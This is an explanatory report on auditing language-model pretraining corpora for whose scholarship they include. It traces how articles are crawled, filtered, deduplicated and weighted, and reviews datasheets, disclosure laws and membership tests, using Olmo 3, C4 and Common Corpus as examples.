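# Auditing pretraining corpora for whose scholarship is represented on a topic

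## How writing becomes training data, and what a source audit asks

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from its pretraining corpus, a collection of writing that developers measure in trillions of words and word fragments. A typical corpus is mostly web pages, along with computer code, academic papers and reference works. These corpora contain a much larger share of the scholarship from some countries, languages and institutions than from others. This imbalance matters most on subjects where scholars disagree partly along national or institutional lines.

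A source audit measures where the texts in all or part of a corpus come from. To audit one topic, such as land reform in Brazil, auditors find the corpus's documents on it, identify each document's language and the country and institution it came from, and compare the resulting shares with a baseline, such as everything scholars have published on the topic. Interpreting the result correctly requires knowing how writing gets into a corpus and what happens to it there.

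### Pretraining, tokens and what comes after

During pretraining, a developer feeds the model stretches of text from the corpus. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over all the tokens the model is trained on. A long text counts for more in that average than a short one, and a text used four times counts for about four times as much as it would if used once. The formula does not include who wrote a text or where it was written.

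Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is a good worked example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the training text along with the finished models. They counted 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining corpus. The figure depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) used a different tokenizer on the same corpus and counted 6.35 trillion. It also left in some repeated web text, but this was only 1.63% of the bytes, too little to explain the gap. Tokenizers also split some languages into more pieces than others, so the measured share of Portuguese in a corpus, for example, can change slightly with the choice of tokenizer.

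Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable results. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 150 billion tokens for an intermediate phase of more selective training and 45 billion for post-training, which is less than 1% of all training tokens. The usual view, which *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) repeats, is that pretraining largely determines a model's general competence with language and later stages refine particular abilities. Those later stages can still substantially change which parts of what a model has learned appear in its answers.

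### From a journal article to an answer

Suppose a historian at a public university in Brazil writes an article in Portuguese on land reform for a journal that the university's history department edits. Publication is already a selection, since it leaves out theses that never became articles and reports that circulated only inside a ministry.

Next, the article has to exist as machine-readable text. If the journal appeared only on paper, the article can't enter a corpus unless someone scans it. A scan is a picture, so software must convert it into characters, which works badly on faint print and unusual layouts. Ettinger and colleagues excluded any PDF in which their conversion software failed on more than one page in 250.

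A crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, then has to reach the article. Many developers do not run their own and start from Common Crawl, a free archive that a small Californian nonprofit has been building since 2008. Baack reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Common Crawl's staff reject the idea that it is a copy of the web. It samples pages from each site, favouring sites that many others link to, and most of its content is in English. It rarely saves PDFs, so it may hold the web page with a journal article's title and abstract but not the article itself. The Olmo 3 team therefore ran a separate crawl for academic PDFs. Their crawler obeyed sites' instructions to keep out and did not bypass paywalls, so an article behind a subscription could enter only if a free copy existed elsewhere.

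Then comes filtering, in which rules and automatic classifiers decide which documents to keep. The Brazilian article would not survive it in Olmo 3, because the team kept only English text. The developers of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) kept English and Chinese pages from Common Crawl, and it would have failed there too. An English translation could pass, and so could an English abstract that stood on its own page. Other filters have nothing to do with language but can still remove scholarship. Ettinger and colleagues dropped PDFs made up of more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, a rule that could catch a paper consisting largely of land-registry statistics. Their counts give an idea of how much disappears along the way:

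| Documents remaining in Olmo 3 | Web pages | Academic PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 252.6 billion | 238 million |
| After the English-only rule and other first filters | 38.8 billion | 160 million |
| After deduplication | 9.7 billion | 156 million |
| After removal of documents with personal information | – | 148 million |
| After the last filters | – | 108 million |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 83.8 million |

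The step that cut the number of PDFs from 238 million to 160 million removed spam and files that failed to convert as well as non-English documents, so the drop does not measure how much non-English scholarship the team discarded. The web column also starts from 104 separate crawls, which saved many of the same pages repeatedly.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, accounts for most of the web pages lost after the first filters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is meant to stop a model from memorising redundant text. The Olmo 3 team kept only the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of nearly identical web pages. If a journal's own site and a commercial aggregator both carry an article as a web page, the surviving copy may be the aggregator's, and an auditor who goes by web address will then credit the article to the wrong place. *OPEN-1B* (2026),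 by contrast, combined two large web collections without removing the overlap between them, so a page that appears in both counts twice.

Developers rarely use the remaining pool of text as it stands. They assign each source a mixture weight, its share of the tokens in the training mix. For *OPEN-1B*, the weights follow the size of each source. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on a set of test tasks, and chose the mixture they calculated would do best. Papers from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, made up about 0.2% of the pool and 0.86% of the final mix, so the average arXiv token appears more than twice. Within the web text, the chosen mixture strongly favoured science, mathematics, technology and software, which left a smaller share for other subjects. The team also repeated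 the web pages that a quality classifier scored highest, up to seven times, and left out the lowest-scoring ones. An article on land reform can therefore be in the pool but not in the mix, and an audit of the pool can give quite different shares from an audit of the mix.

A document in the mix may never be used in training. *OPEN-1B* trained on 400 billion tokens from a mix of about 450 billion, leaving out roughly a tenth of the text. In *SwaFlow*, a run of 2 trillion tokens uses only about a third of the Olmo 3 corpus. Documents that are used arrive in fragments. The *OPEN-1B* pipeline joined texts end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, or around 3,000 English words. A 9,000-word journal article would span several windows, and the historian's name and university, on the first page, would usually fall in a different window from the conclusions. The model could then learn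 an argument with little to connect it to the person who made it.

In the last step, someone asks the model a question. The answer depends on the question's wording and language, on post-training, and often on retrieval, in which the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval can supply the Brazilian article even if every earlier step dropped it. Without retrieval, the model can still fail to mention an article that survived every earlier step, because the answer has room for only three names and includes others.

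### Four things that are easily confused

Arguments about whose scholarship language models reflect often fail to distinguish between what scholars have published, what the corpus contains, what the model has learned and what it outputs. Each needs a different kind of measurement. Bibliographic databases record what scholars have published, though with gaps. Researchers can measure what a corpus contains by counting documents or tokens. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, and researchers can measure it only indirectly, for instance by checking whether a base model assigns a high probability to the right author when completing a citation. A model's output is the text users receive, and researchers can sample it without access to the corpus.

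Suppose a chatbot, asked in English for the leading scholars of Brazilian land reform, names mostly people at universities in the United States. Those people may have published most of the work, or a language filter may have removed the Portuguese literature from the corpus. The corpus may also have included that literature, but the model may have trained on it only once and on English-language accounts many times. Or the model might readily name Brazilian scholars when asked in Portuguese. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. A source audit provides direct evidence about filtering, but it cannot rule out that the answer depends on the language of the question. Connecting a corpus to a model's answers takes separate experiments, which trace outputs back to training documents or retrain a model on different ones.

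A corpus may also lack an article but contain reviews of it, later papers that dispute it, or an encyclopedia entry that summarises it. The model can then learn the article's thesis second-hand, in another language and in someone else's framing, which a count of original texts will miss.

### What counts as scholarship, as contested and as an origin

In a source audit, scholarship means work that researchers write mainly for other researchers and publish through a channel with some form of editorial or peer review. It also includes the theses and working papers that universities and research institutes issue. Journal articles, monographs, edited volumes and conference papers qualify, but news reports, encyclopedias, blogs and forum posts do not, even when they discuss research. A corpus's own labels cannot replace this definition. Ettinger and colleagues describe their PDFs as academic documents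 and started their crawler from academic sites and paper repositories, yet at one stage they had to remove about 5% of the files because these contained personal information and were not the kind of document that people write for the public.

A subject is contested when informed scholars hold incompatible views on it and the available evidence has not settled the matter. The claim that vaccines cause autism is publicly controversial but not contested in this sense, because specialists agree that it is false. Most subjects have both settled and contested parts. For example, historians agree that Brazil's military government enacted a Land Statute in 1964, but they dispute whether the government meant it to redistribute land or to head off redistribution. Audits are most useful on the contested parts, where an author's position may correlate with their country, language or employer. An auditor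 cannot assume this correlation and needs research on each subject to check whether it exists.

A text's origin can mean the country where its authors work (geographic origin), the language in which it first appeared (linguistic origin), or the university, research institute or other body to which its authors belong (institutional origin). Some audits count publishers or websites as the institutions instead because they are easier to identify, which changes what the result means. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) also treat language, geographic location and web domain as separate measurements in *What's in My Big Data?*, their analysis of ten corpora.

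These kinds of origin have to be separate because they often differ. A Brazilian economist at a London university may write in English for a journal that a Dutch company publishes. The article is British by workplace, Brazilian by the author's nationality, and Dutch by publisher. All ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues studied are English-language collections, so measuring linguistic origin in them would reveal very little, but the amount of work by scholars in Brazil who write in English could still vary a great deal between them. Some training text has no origin of this sort. For example, the intermediate phase of Olmo 3's training includes 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that another language model generated from Reddit discussions.

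### Why audits mostly use open corpora

The companies behind the most widely used models do not publish their corpora. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on five criteria: whether they disclose the size, languages and subject areas of their training data, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description would allow someone to reproduce it. The average score was 15%. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met none of the criteria, and only IBM met all five. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of 38 summaries, reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls.

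Direct audits therefore mostly examine corpora that anyone can download, such as the Olmo 3 text or the collections that Elazar and colleagues searched. The findings may carry over to closed models. Mozilla (2024) found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 had trained on Common Crawl, so open and closed corpora have often shared much of their raw material. But developers filter and weight that material differently, and Baack notes that several of the largest companies run their own crawlers. Some also license text from publishers, and of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM disclosed which licensed sources it used. A closed corpus could contain a great deal of subscription-only scholarship that no open corpus has, and nobody outside the company could count it.

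## What is on record about a corpus's sources

Anyone can download an open corpus, but the files usually contain very little about who wrote each text or where. Developers, outside researchers and, more recently, regulators have tried to supply that information. Their records cover websites, languages and datasets fairly well but hardly cover authors and universities.

### Datasheets and data statements

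In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed standard documents to accompany a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues called theirs datasheets, after the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In a datasheet, the dataset's creators answer a fixed list of questions about why they built it, what it contains and how they collected and processed it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed their data statements for language data and gave more space to describing the people who produced the text.

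A few fields in datasheets and data statements bear on whose work a corpus includes. In a datasheet, the creators state whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and whether the sample is representative, for example in geographic coverage. Determining whether a collection of articles on Brazilian land reform is representative would take most of the work of a source audit. A data statement records the variety of language, such as Brazilian rather than European Portuguese, and the writers' native languages, so it could show that many authors in an English-language collection were native speakers of Portuguese. Neither format has a standard field for a writer's university or institute.

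Both formats suit datasets whose creators know who produced each item. Elazar and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern labels and the people who assign them, which matter little for pretraining text. Describing the authors is also hard because web pages often don't identify them, as Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) observed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They recommended that developers instead document the websites a corpus came from, the text in it and the text that filters removed. They did this for C4, whose makers had published only the code to rebuild it.

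### Websites and the countries that host them

C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. Google researchers built it to train T5, an early large language model. They kept only pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 0.99. After this and other filters, the corpus had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

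Dodge and colleagues ranked the websites in C4 by number of tokens, and Google Patents came first. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, news sites such as the New York Times and Al Jazeera, and the scholarly publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer. C4 therefore contains a fair amount of research, but the ranking shows only who published it. PLOS is American and Frontiers is Swiss, but both publish authors from all over the world.

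The mix of publishers can affect how a corpus describes a subject. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on T5 also favoured "Jewish" over "Arab" when choosing which of two people a good or bad description fitted. Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show that the text caused the model's bias.

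A web address can mislead an auditor about where a text originated, as the patents in C4 show. C4 contains about 90,700 patents from Google Patents, which uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. Of these, 78% came from the US patent office, 4,554 from Japan's and 2,283 from China's. More than a tenth came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, although some of those offices also accept translations from applicants. An auditor who looked only at the address and the detected language would record an invention from Osaka as English text from an American company, and would make the same mistake with a Portuguese article that an aggregator had translated.

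To estimate which countries C4 represents, Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages. Servers in the United States held 51.3% of them. As the paper words it, India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. That puts India at about 1.7% of the sample and the other three at very roughly 90, 54 and 27 pages. These four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. But many websites rent servers abroad, so Nigeria's low count may reflect where sites are hosted more than how much Nigerians write.

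Elazar and colleagues later made similar measurements on ten corpora with two tools. The first counts features of every document by dividing the job among many processors. It finds duplicates without holding all the text in memory by replacing each document with a short code that is the same for identical texts. The second is a search index that returns the documents containing a given word or phrase. With these tools they could analyse more than 35 terabytes on a single machine with 224 processors.

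Five of the ten corpora had web addresses, and the team looked up the server locations of 100,000 addresses from each of the five. Most pages were on servers in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. The C4 audit found the same pattern, but both teams used location data from the same company, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the data is accurate. The endings of the addresses were less useful for finding location because 60.1% to 77.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, came from .com sites, which people in any country can register.

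The results for RedPajama, one of the five corpora, need particular care. The company Together built it to reproduce the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, and it includes a copy of C4. Its usable addresses probably come mostly from that copy. Elazar and colleagues counted 15.66 million domains in RedPajama and 15.67 million in C4, with almost the same spread of tokens across domains. C4 is only about 15% of the size of RedPajama in tokens, so the server locations may reveal little about the other 85%.

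The language results mostly confirm that the corpus builders' English filters worked. A detector classified between 95.9% and 100% of documents in each corpus as English. For scholarship, the most useful comparison is between S2ORC, a collection of 11.2 million academic papers, and peS2o, a cleaned version of 8.2 million papers for training language models. The English share was 96.4% in S2ORC, which leaves about 400,000 papers that the detector did not classify as English, and 100.00% in peS2o. The geographic analysis left out the two corpora that consist entirely of scholarship because neither includes web addresses.

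### What filters remove

C4's builders dropped any page that contained a word from a list of obscene or sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this rule and compared the two versions. The rule had removed about 30 million documents, which were 8% of all documents but held 21% of the tokens. The average removed document was therefore about 1,400 tokens long, more than three times the average of those that remained. A long text has more chances to contain a listed word, so a full article was more likely to be removed than its abstract. The list included "sex", so a medical study could be removed just for reporting results by sex.

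The team grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than documents that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. The team read a sample of the removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

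They also used a model trained on 60 million tweets to label each document's dialect. The word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English (the model's term for a dialect associated with Hispanic Americans), compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These differences probably reflect everyday writing more than scholarship, because Black and Hispanic scholars mostly publish in standard academic English, which the model would tend to label as White-aligned. For journal articles, subject is likely to matter more than dialect, and the word list is especially likely to remove research on sexuality or reproductive health.

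Comparing a corpus with what its builders started from is harder when nobody has kept the unfiltered version. Hagar and Bandy (2025), in *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, released two resources that help. One gives statistics for each web domain in 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The other lists the web addresses in C4 and two other training corpora, Falcon RefinedWeb and CulturaX. With both, an auditor can calculate how well a domain survived filtering:

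retention = (domain's share of pages in the training corpus) / (domain's share of pages in the crawl)

A value of 1 means that the domain kept its share, and 0 means that none of its pages survived. If a Brazilian journal's domain is also missing from the crawl, the filters did not cause its absence from the corpus. The crawl has to be the one the corpus was built from, which for C4 is the April 2019 snapshot. A low value for a Portuguese-language journal in C4 would show only that the English filter worked.

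Domain counts can't separate a journal's articles from its submission guidelines. The released list for C4, *c4 en urls*, has only two columns, the name of the corpus and the address, so an auditor would need the corpus itself to tell articles from guidelines. Common Crawl's index covers more than 2 billion pages and also records each page's host, detected languages and file type, according to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to searching it. An auditor could use the file type to count the PDFs that Common Crawl saved from a university's website.

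### Who makes the datasets

Another approach is to record who assembles datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins and licences of AI training data, did this by hand for nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets dating from 1990 to 2024. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that these datasets cover 608 languages and come from 659 organisations in 67 countries. It also reports that the number of languages and countries had grown, but their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013.

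The team measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country or language contributes equally and approaches 1 when one contributes everything. The coefficient stayed above 0.7. Organisations in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text tokens, and those in Africa and South America for less than 0.2% of any type of content. New countries can join without changing the coefficient much if their datasets are small and the established producers keep adding large ones.

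These figures describe the organisations that built the datasets, and the writers may be elsewhere. If a Californian university compiles articles by Brazilian historians, the text counts as North American, so the South American share of authors could be well above 0.2%. The audit also shows that licence terms can get lost when people build new datasets from old ones. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. An author's name or affiliation could be lost in the same way, although Longpre and colleagues did not measure that.

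### What the law makes developers disclose

None of these methods works on a corpus that a developer keeps private, and this is where disclosure laws could help most. The European Union's AI Act has required a public summary of training content for newly released general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must include:

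| Training text | Minimum disclosure |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | Name and link for any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the others |
| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names, dates, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Text licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are licences, and for which types of data, such as text or images |
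| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| The training data as a whole | Size in one of three ranges, languages, and national or regional characteristics if relevant and readily available |

The list of domains would be the most useful item for a source audit. Three-quarters of the domains that Elazar and colleagues counted in C4 supplied fewer than 3,900 tokens each, and only 1% supplied more than about 137,000. Twenty articles of 9,000 words would put a journal's site in that top 1%, so a list of the top 10% would include many small scholarly sites. Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission requires only the main part of each address, so all the journals on one university's site would appear as a single entry.

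This rule applies only to pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. A developer that took its web text from Common Crawl only has to name Common Crawl. Licensed text is even less visible. If a developer licensed a university press's entire catalogue, the summary would need only a tick beside "text". The European Commission's *General FAQ* nevertheless tells rightsholders to expect detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets. The Commission asks so little about licensed text because rightsholders already know about their own contracts. That makes sense for copyright, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whose scholarship a model has learned from. The Commission lists linguistic and cultural diversity and academic research among the reasons for having the summaries.

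The size ranges are also too broad for anyone to calculate shares from them. The middle range, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, includes both Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens and OpenWebText's 7.8 billion. Developers don't have to reveal how much of each source they used. The Commission recommends that they voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they crawled a particular domain.

Few developers published summaries in the first months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four in January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points of detail. The summary for the Swiss Apertus models scored highest on transparency, at 93%, and the Phi-4 document scored lowest,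 at 33%. Under the question about public data, Microsoft had written only that it followed laws on personal information.

A summary can score high and still reveal little about sources. Bria AI scored 87% for a model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The most informative example for linguistic origin was Bielik, a Polish model whose developers used an optional comments box to mention Polish legal and administrative text and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

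Many more summaries existed by the time enforcement began in August 2026. AIAL, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, reviewed 38 of them and found that none named the websites the developer had crawled. An outsider could learn from such summaries that a model was trained on Common Crawl and on text in several languages, but not whether the training data included even one Brazilian journal, let alone what share of the work on land reform came from Brazil.

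California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a similar weakness. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including their sources or owners, the number and types of items, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. The law doesn't require developers to report the language of the text or the country or affiliation of its authors. Its wording also concerns the owners of datasets, so a developer could apparently name Common Crawl without naming any of the websites in it.

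### Testing a model for undisclosed text

Researchers have tried to infer what a closed corpus contains by testing the model trained on it. In a phrase-completion test, they give the model the start of a distinctive passage and check whether it continues word for word. They have used this test to look for Chinese state media in the training data of commercial models. If a model reproduces 50 unusual words exactly, without retrieval, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. However, the passage may have come from a review or blog that quoted the original article, and the article itself may not have been in the corpus.

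A failed completion is much weaker evidence of a text's absence than a successful one is of its presence. Models memorise only a small part of what they train on, and they are more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times. A developer may also have trained the model not to recite long passages. Comparisons between countries are therefore unreliable. If a model completes passages from 30 of 100 American articles and 2 of 100 Brazilian ones, the corpus might still contain all 200, with more copies and quotations of the American ones.

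Membership tests are meant to detect whether a model trained on a document, even when the model can't recite it. The simplest version calculates the average of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the document, the same quantity that pretraining lowers. If the average falls below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the model trained on the document. But some texts, such as those full of stock phrases, are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. More elaborate versions compare the result with that of another model or use only the least predictable words. These tests have been tried on models trained on the Pile, an open corpus whose contents anyone can check. They often do little better than guessing when the texts the model didn't train on come from the same sources and period as those it did. Many commercial services also don't return the probabilities that the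 tests need.

Testing many documents at once does not solve the problem. Imagine 1,000 Brazilian articles, of which a corpus contains 100. A test that flags 60% of the articles in the corpus and 50% of the others will flag 510 articles. An auditor who knows both error rates can recover the right answer:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.51 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 10%

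But if the auditor believes the false-alarm rate is 48% instead of 50%, the estimate rises to 25%. Measuring the error rates that precisely would require Portuguese articles already known to be in or out of the corpus, and these are rarely available for a closed model.

### The fields an auditor can expect to find

For open corpora, an audit starts from whatever the builders recorded with each document. Elazar and colleagues list these fields for the ten corpora they studied:

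| Information recorded with documents | Corpora that have it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Web address | 5, though apparently only for part of RedPajama |
| Date of collection | 7 |
| Language, subject or sub-collection | 7 |
| Document identifier | 8 |
| Author | 0 |
| Author's affiliation | 0 |
| Original language | 0 |

Corpora built from web crawls usually record each page's address and crawl date, and the language is either recorded or easy to detect. But the crawl date can be decades later than the publication date, and a language detector will label a translation with the language it was translated into. Authors and affiliations sometimes survive in the text, usually on an article's first page. In collections such as S2ORC, the document identifier can also be used to look up the authors in a bibliographic database. A journal article saved as an ordinary web page has no such identifier.

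## How scholarly writing gets into a corpus or is left out

Much of the selection happens before a developer filters anything, when database operators decide which journals to list and publishers decide who can read them. Later stages, from crawling to the final training mix, change the balance of countries, languages and institutions again, often through rules meant for other purposes.

### Indexing

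Universities have long relied on two commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, to find and count journal articles. Ruiter reports in *Towards Citation Justice* (2026) that both accept only articles with an English abstract. A Brazilian history journal that publishes entirely in Portuguese can't get in, so its editors have a reason to add English abstracts. An English-only corpus may then keep only the abstract, perhaps 200 words of a 9,000-word article.

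OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, has no language requirement. In June 2025, Ruiter, a librarian at Maastricht University, searched OpenAlex and Web of Science for work on dementia among Indigenous peoples. After she removed duplicates, OpenAlex had 1,034 titles and Web of Science had 570, and only 165 were in both. OpenAlex returned about twice as many articles with authors in non-Western countries (237, compared with 117), but these made up between a fifth and a quarter of the results in each database. Ruiter's search terms were in English, and most of the peoples they named live in Western countries, which limited what either database could return.

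A crawler can find a journal that Web of Science does not index, so the journal can still end up in a corpus. But builders of scholarly collections often start from a catalogue, such as OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar (the Allen Institute for AI's search engine for papers), so an article missing from the catalogue is also missing from the collection.

### Paywalls, licences and pirated copies

A catalogue entry contains only a title and perhaps an abstract, so corpus builders still need the full text. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) had PDFs for 28.9 million papers when they built *S2ORC*, but they released the full text of only the 8.1 million they could identify as open access (free for anyone to read). For the other PDFs, they released only the bibliographies and any abstracts they had.

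A paper counted as open access in S2ORC if it came from one of three open archives or had a DOI that another database listed as free to read. A DOI is a permanent identifier that publishers pay to register, and only 64.3% of the papers in S2ORC have one. A small university journal that put all its papers online for free could still fail this test if it had never registered DOIs.

Some developers also require an open licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text for any purpose. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, applied this rule to an eight-terabyte corpus and rejected licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. This excludes a university journal that chooses a non-commercial licence to stop companies from reselling its articles. They also rejected OpenAlex because its licence information is often wrong. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025),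 in *Common Corpus*, accepted similar licences but did use OpenAlex, so the two corpora contain different papers.

Companies can pay for text behind paywalls. In 2024 Informa, the British owner of the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to its content, and the American publisher Wiley reported $23 million from licensing material to a technology company it didn't name. Both publish authors from many countries, but mostly in English. A history department in Brazil that edits one journal is much less likely to get such an offer.

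Others took text without paying. Court records show that some companies downloaded books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books and articles without permission. In a June 2025 ruling, the US federal judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, at least five million of them from Library Genesis, and had trained models on selections from the library it assembled. He held that the training was lawful but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The settlement that followed covers only about half a million titles, partly because books had to be registered with the US Copyright Office to qualify. The public list of those titles is therefore a poor guide to how much Portuguese or Brazilian scholarship the downloads contained. Open corpora now mostly avoid such copies. Langlais and colleagues recount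 that Books3, a set of pirated books that many developers had used, went offline after a takedown notice.

### The scholarly collections in open corpora

Open corpora get most of their full-length scholarship from a few collections:

| Collection | Size | Languages | What tilts its contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2ORC, 2019 release | 81.1 million papers, 8.1 million with full text | English | Open-access status and DOIs |
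| peS2o, cleaned from S2ORC | 8.2 million papers | English | As for S2ORC |
| arXiv | More than 2.4 million papers | Almost all English | Physics, mathematics and computer science |
| PubMed Central, open-access part | 2.6 million papers when S2ORC appeared | Mostly English | Medicine and biology; a US government archive |
| Open Science, part of Common Corpus | 19.2 million documents, 281 billion tokens | Nearly 85% of documents in English | Open licences; extra French, Spanish and German material |
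| Institutional Books | About 983,000 volumes, 242 billion tokens | More than 250 | Old books that Harvard's library acquired |

The table doesn't give shares by country because the collections do not report them. The "creator" field in Common Corpus names the institution that published, collected or curated a document, which is often not the author's employer.

Lo and colleagues' filtering of S2ORC shows how hard it can be to tell how much non-English work a corpus has lost. They first discarded 80.0 million records that had fewer than 100 characters of text, without checking their language. They then discarded 15.2 million that were not mainly in English, about 16% of the records with enough text to check. Journals that supply no abstract to international databases may well publish in other languages more often, so the total loss of non-English work could be much larger than 15.2 million.

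Lo and colleagues limited their corpus to English because their text-extraction software made more mistakes on other languages. They also tried to remove dissertations and reports because the software was not designed for them. This second exclusion removes more scholarship where researchers publish much of their work as theses or institute reports.

To build the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues took openly licensed papers from peS2o, PubMed Central and arXiv. They also included the abstract of every arXiv paper, because arXiv releases all abstracts for free reuse. A physicist whose arXiv paper has a restrictive licence is therefore still represented by its abstract, while a historian whose paper has the same licence may be entirely absent. The team then removed non-English text.

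Common Corpus is the main exception to this English-only pattern. Papers found through OpenAlex make up 68% of the tokens in its Open Science part. Pleias, the Paris company behind the corpus, added separate collections of French (17%), Spanish (6%) and German (3%) research, partly to include European material that OpenAlex covers poorly. There is no separate Portuguese collection. In Common Corpus as a whole, Langlais and colleagues counted 10.3 billion tokens of Portuguese, about 0.5% of the total, compared with 275 billion of French and 36 billion of Latin.

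The Latin comes largely from digitised library books. Old books and newspapers supply 44% of the tokens in Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues describe their sources as institutions in the United States and the European Union, though they also list newspapers from New Zealand's national library. They included work by an author outside the United States only if the author had died at least 70 years ago, and if they could not identify the author, they generally took only works from before 1884. Such a collection can include nineteenth-century European travellers' accounts of Brazilian plantations but nothing by the historians who have argued about the Land Statute of 1964.

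Institutional Books, which Harvard's library released in 2025, has the same limit on dates. Its range of languages also reflects what librarians in Massachusetts bought, which may differ from what scholars in each country were reading. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on English text from 1700 to 1913, and 97.7% of their 54 billion tokens came from Institutional Books. To keep modern information out, they deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names, along with publishers' addresses and similar lines on title pages. Those lines are some of the best evidence of where a book came from, so an auditor would need to go back to the library's original records.

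### How Common Crawl chooses pages

These collections are small compared with the web text in a typical corpus. Langlais and colleagues describe an investigation that found less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, overlapped with Common Corpus.

Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen pages mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a domain. For a domain x, it is

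H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other domains y

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A direct link adds 1 to the score, a connection through one other domain adds 1/2, and so on. Suppose one journal has links from 20 domains that nobody else links to. Its score is 20. Another journal has a single link, but from a site to which 10,000 other domains link. Its score is 1 + 10,000/2 = 5,001. A mention on one prominent site can thus count for far more than the attention of 20 small departments.

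A domain with a higher score is more likely to enter a crawl, and Common Crawl saves more of its pages. Baack reports that the score applies to the whole domain, so a journal on a large university's website benefits from all the links to that university, unlike a journal with its own address. Common Crawl gives higher priority to pages that are new or not recently visited, but about half of the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared before. Its crawler runs on computers in the United States, and many multilingual sites send American visitors the English version. If a Brazilian institute has pages in Portuguese and English, the crawl may therefore include only the English ones.

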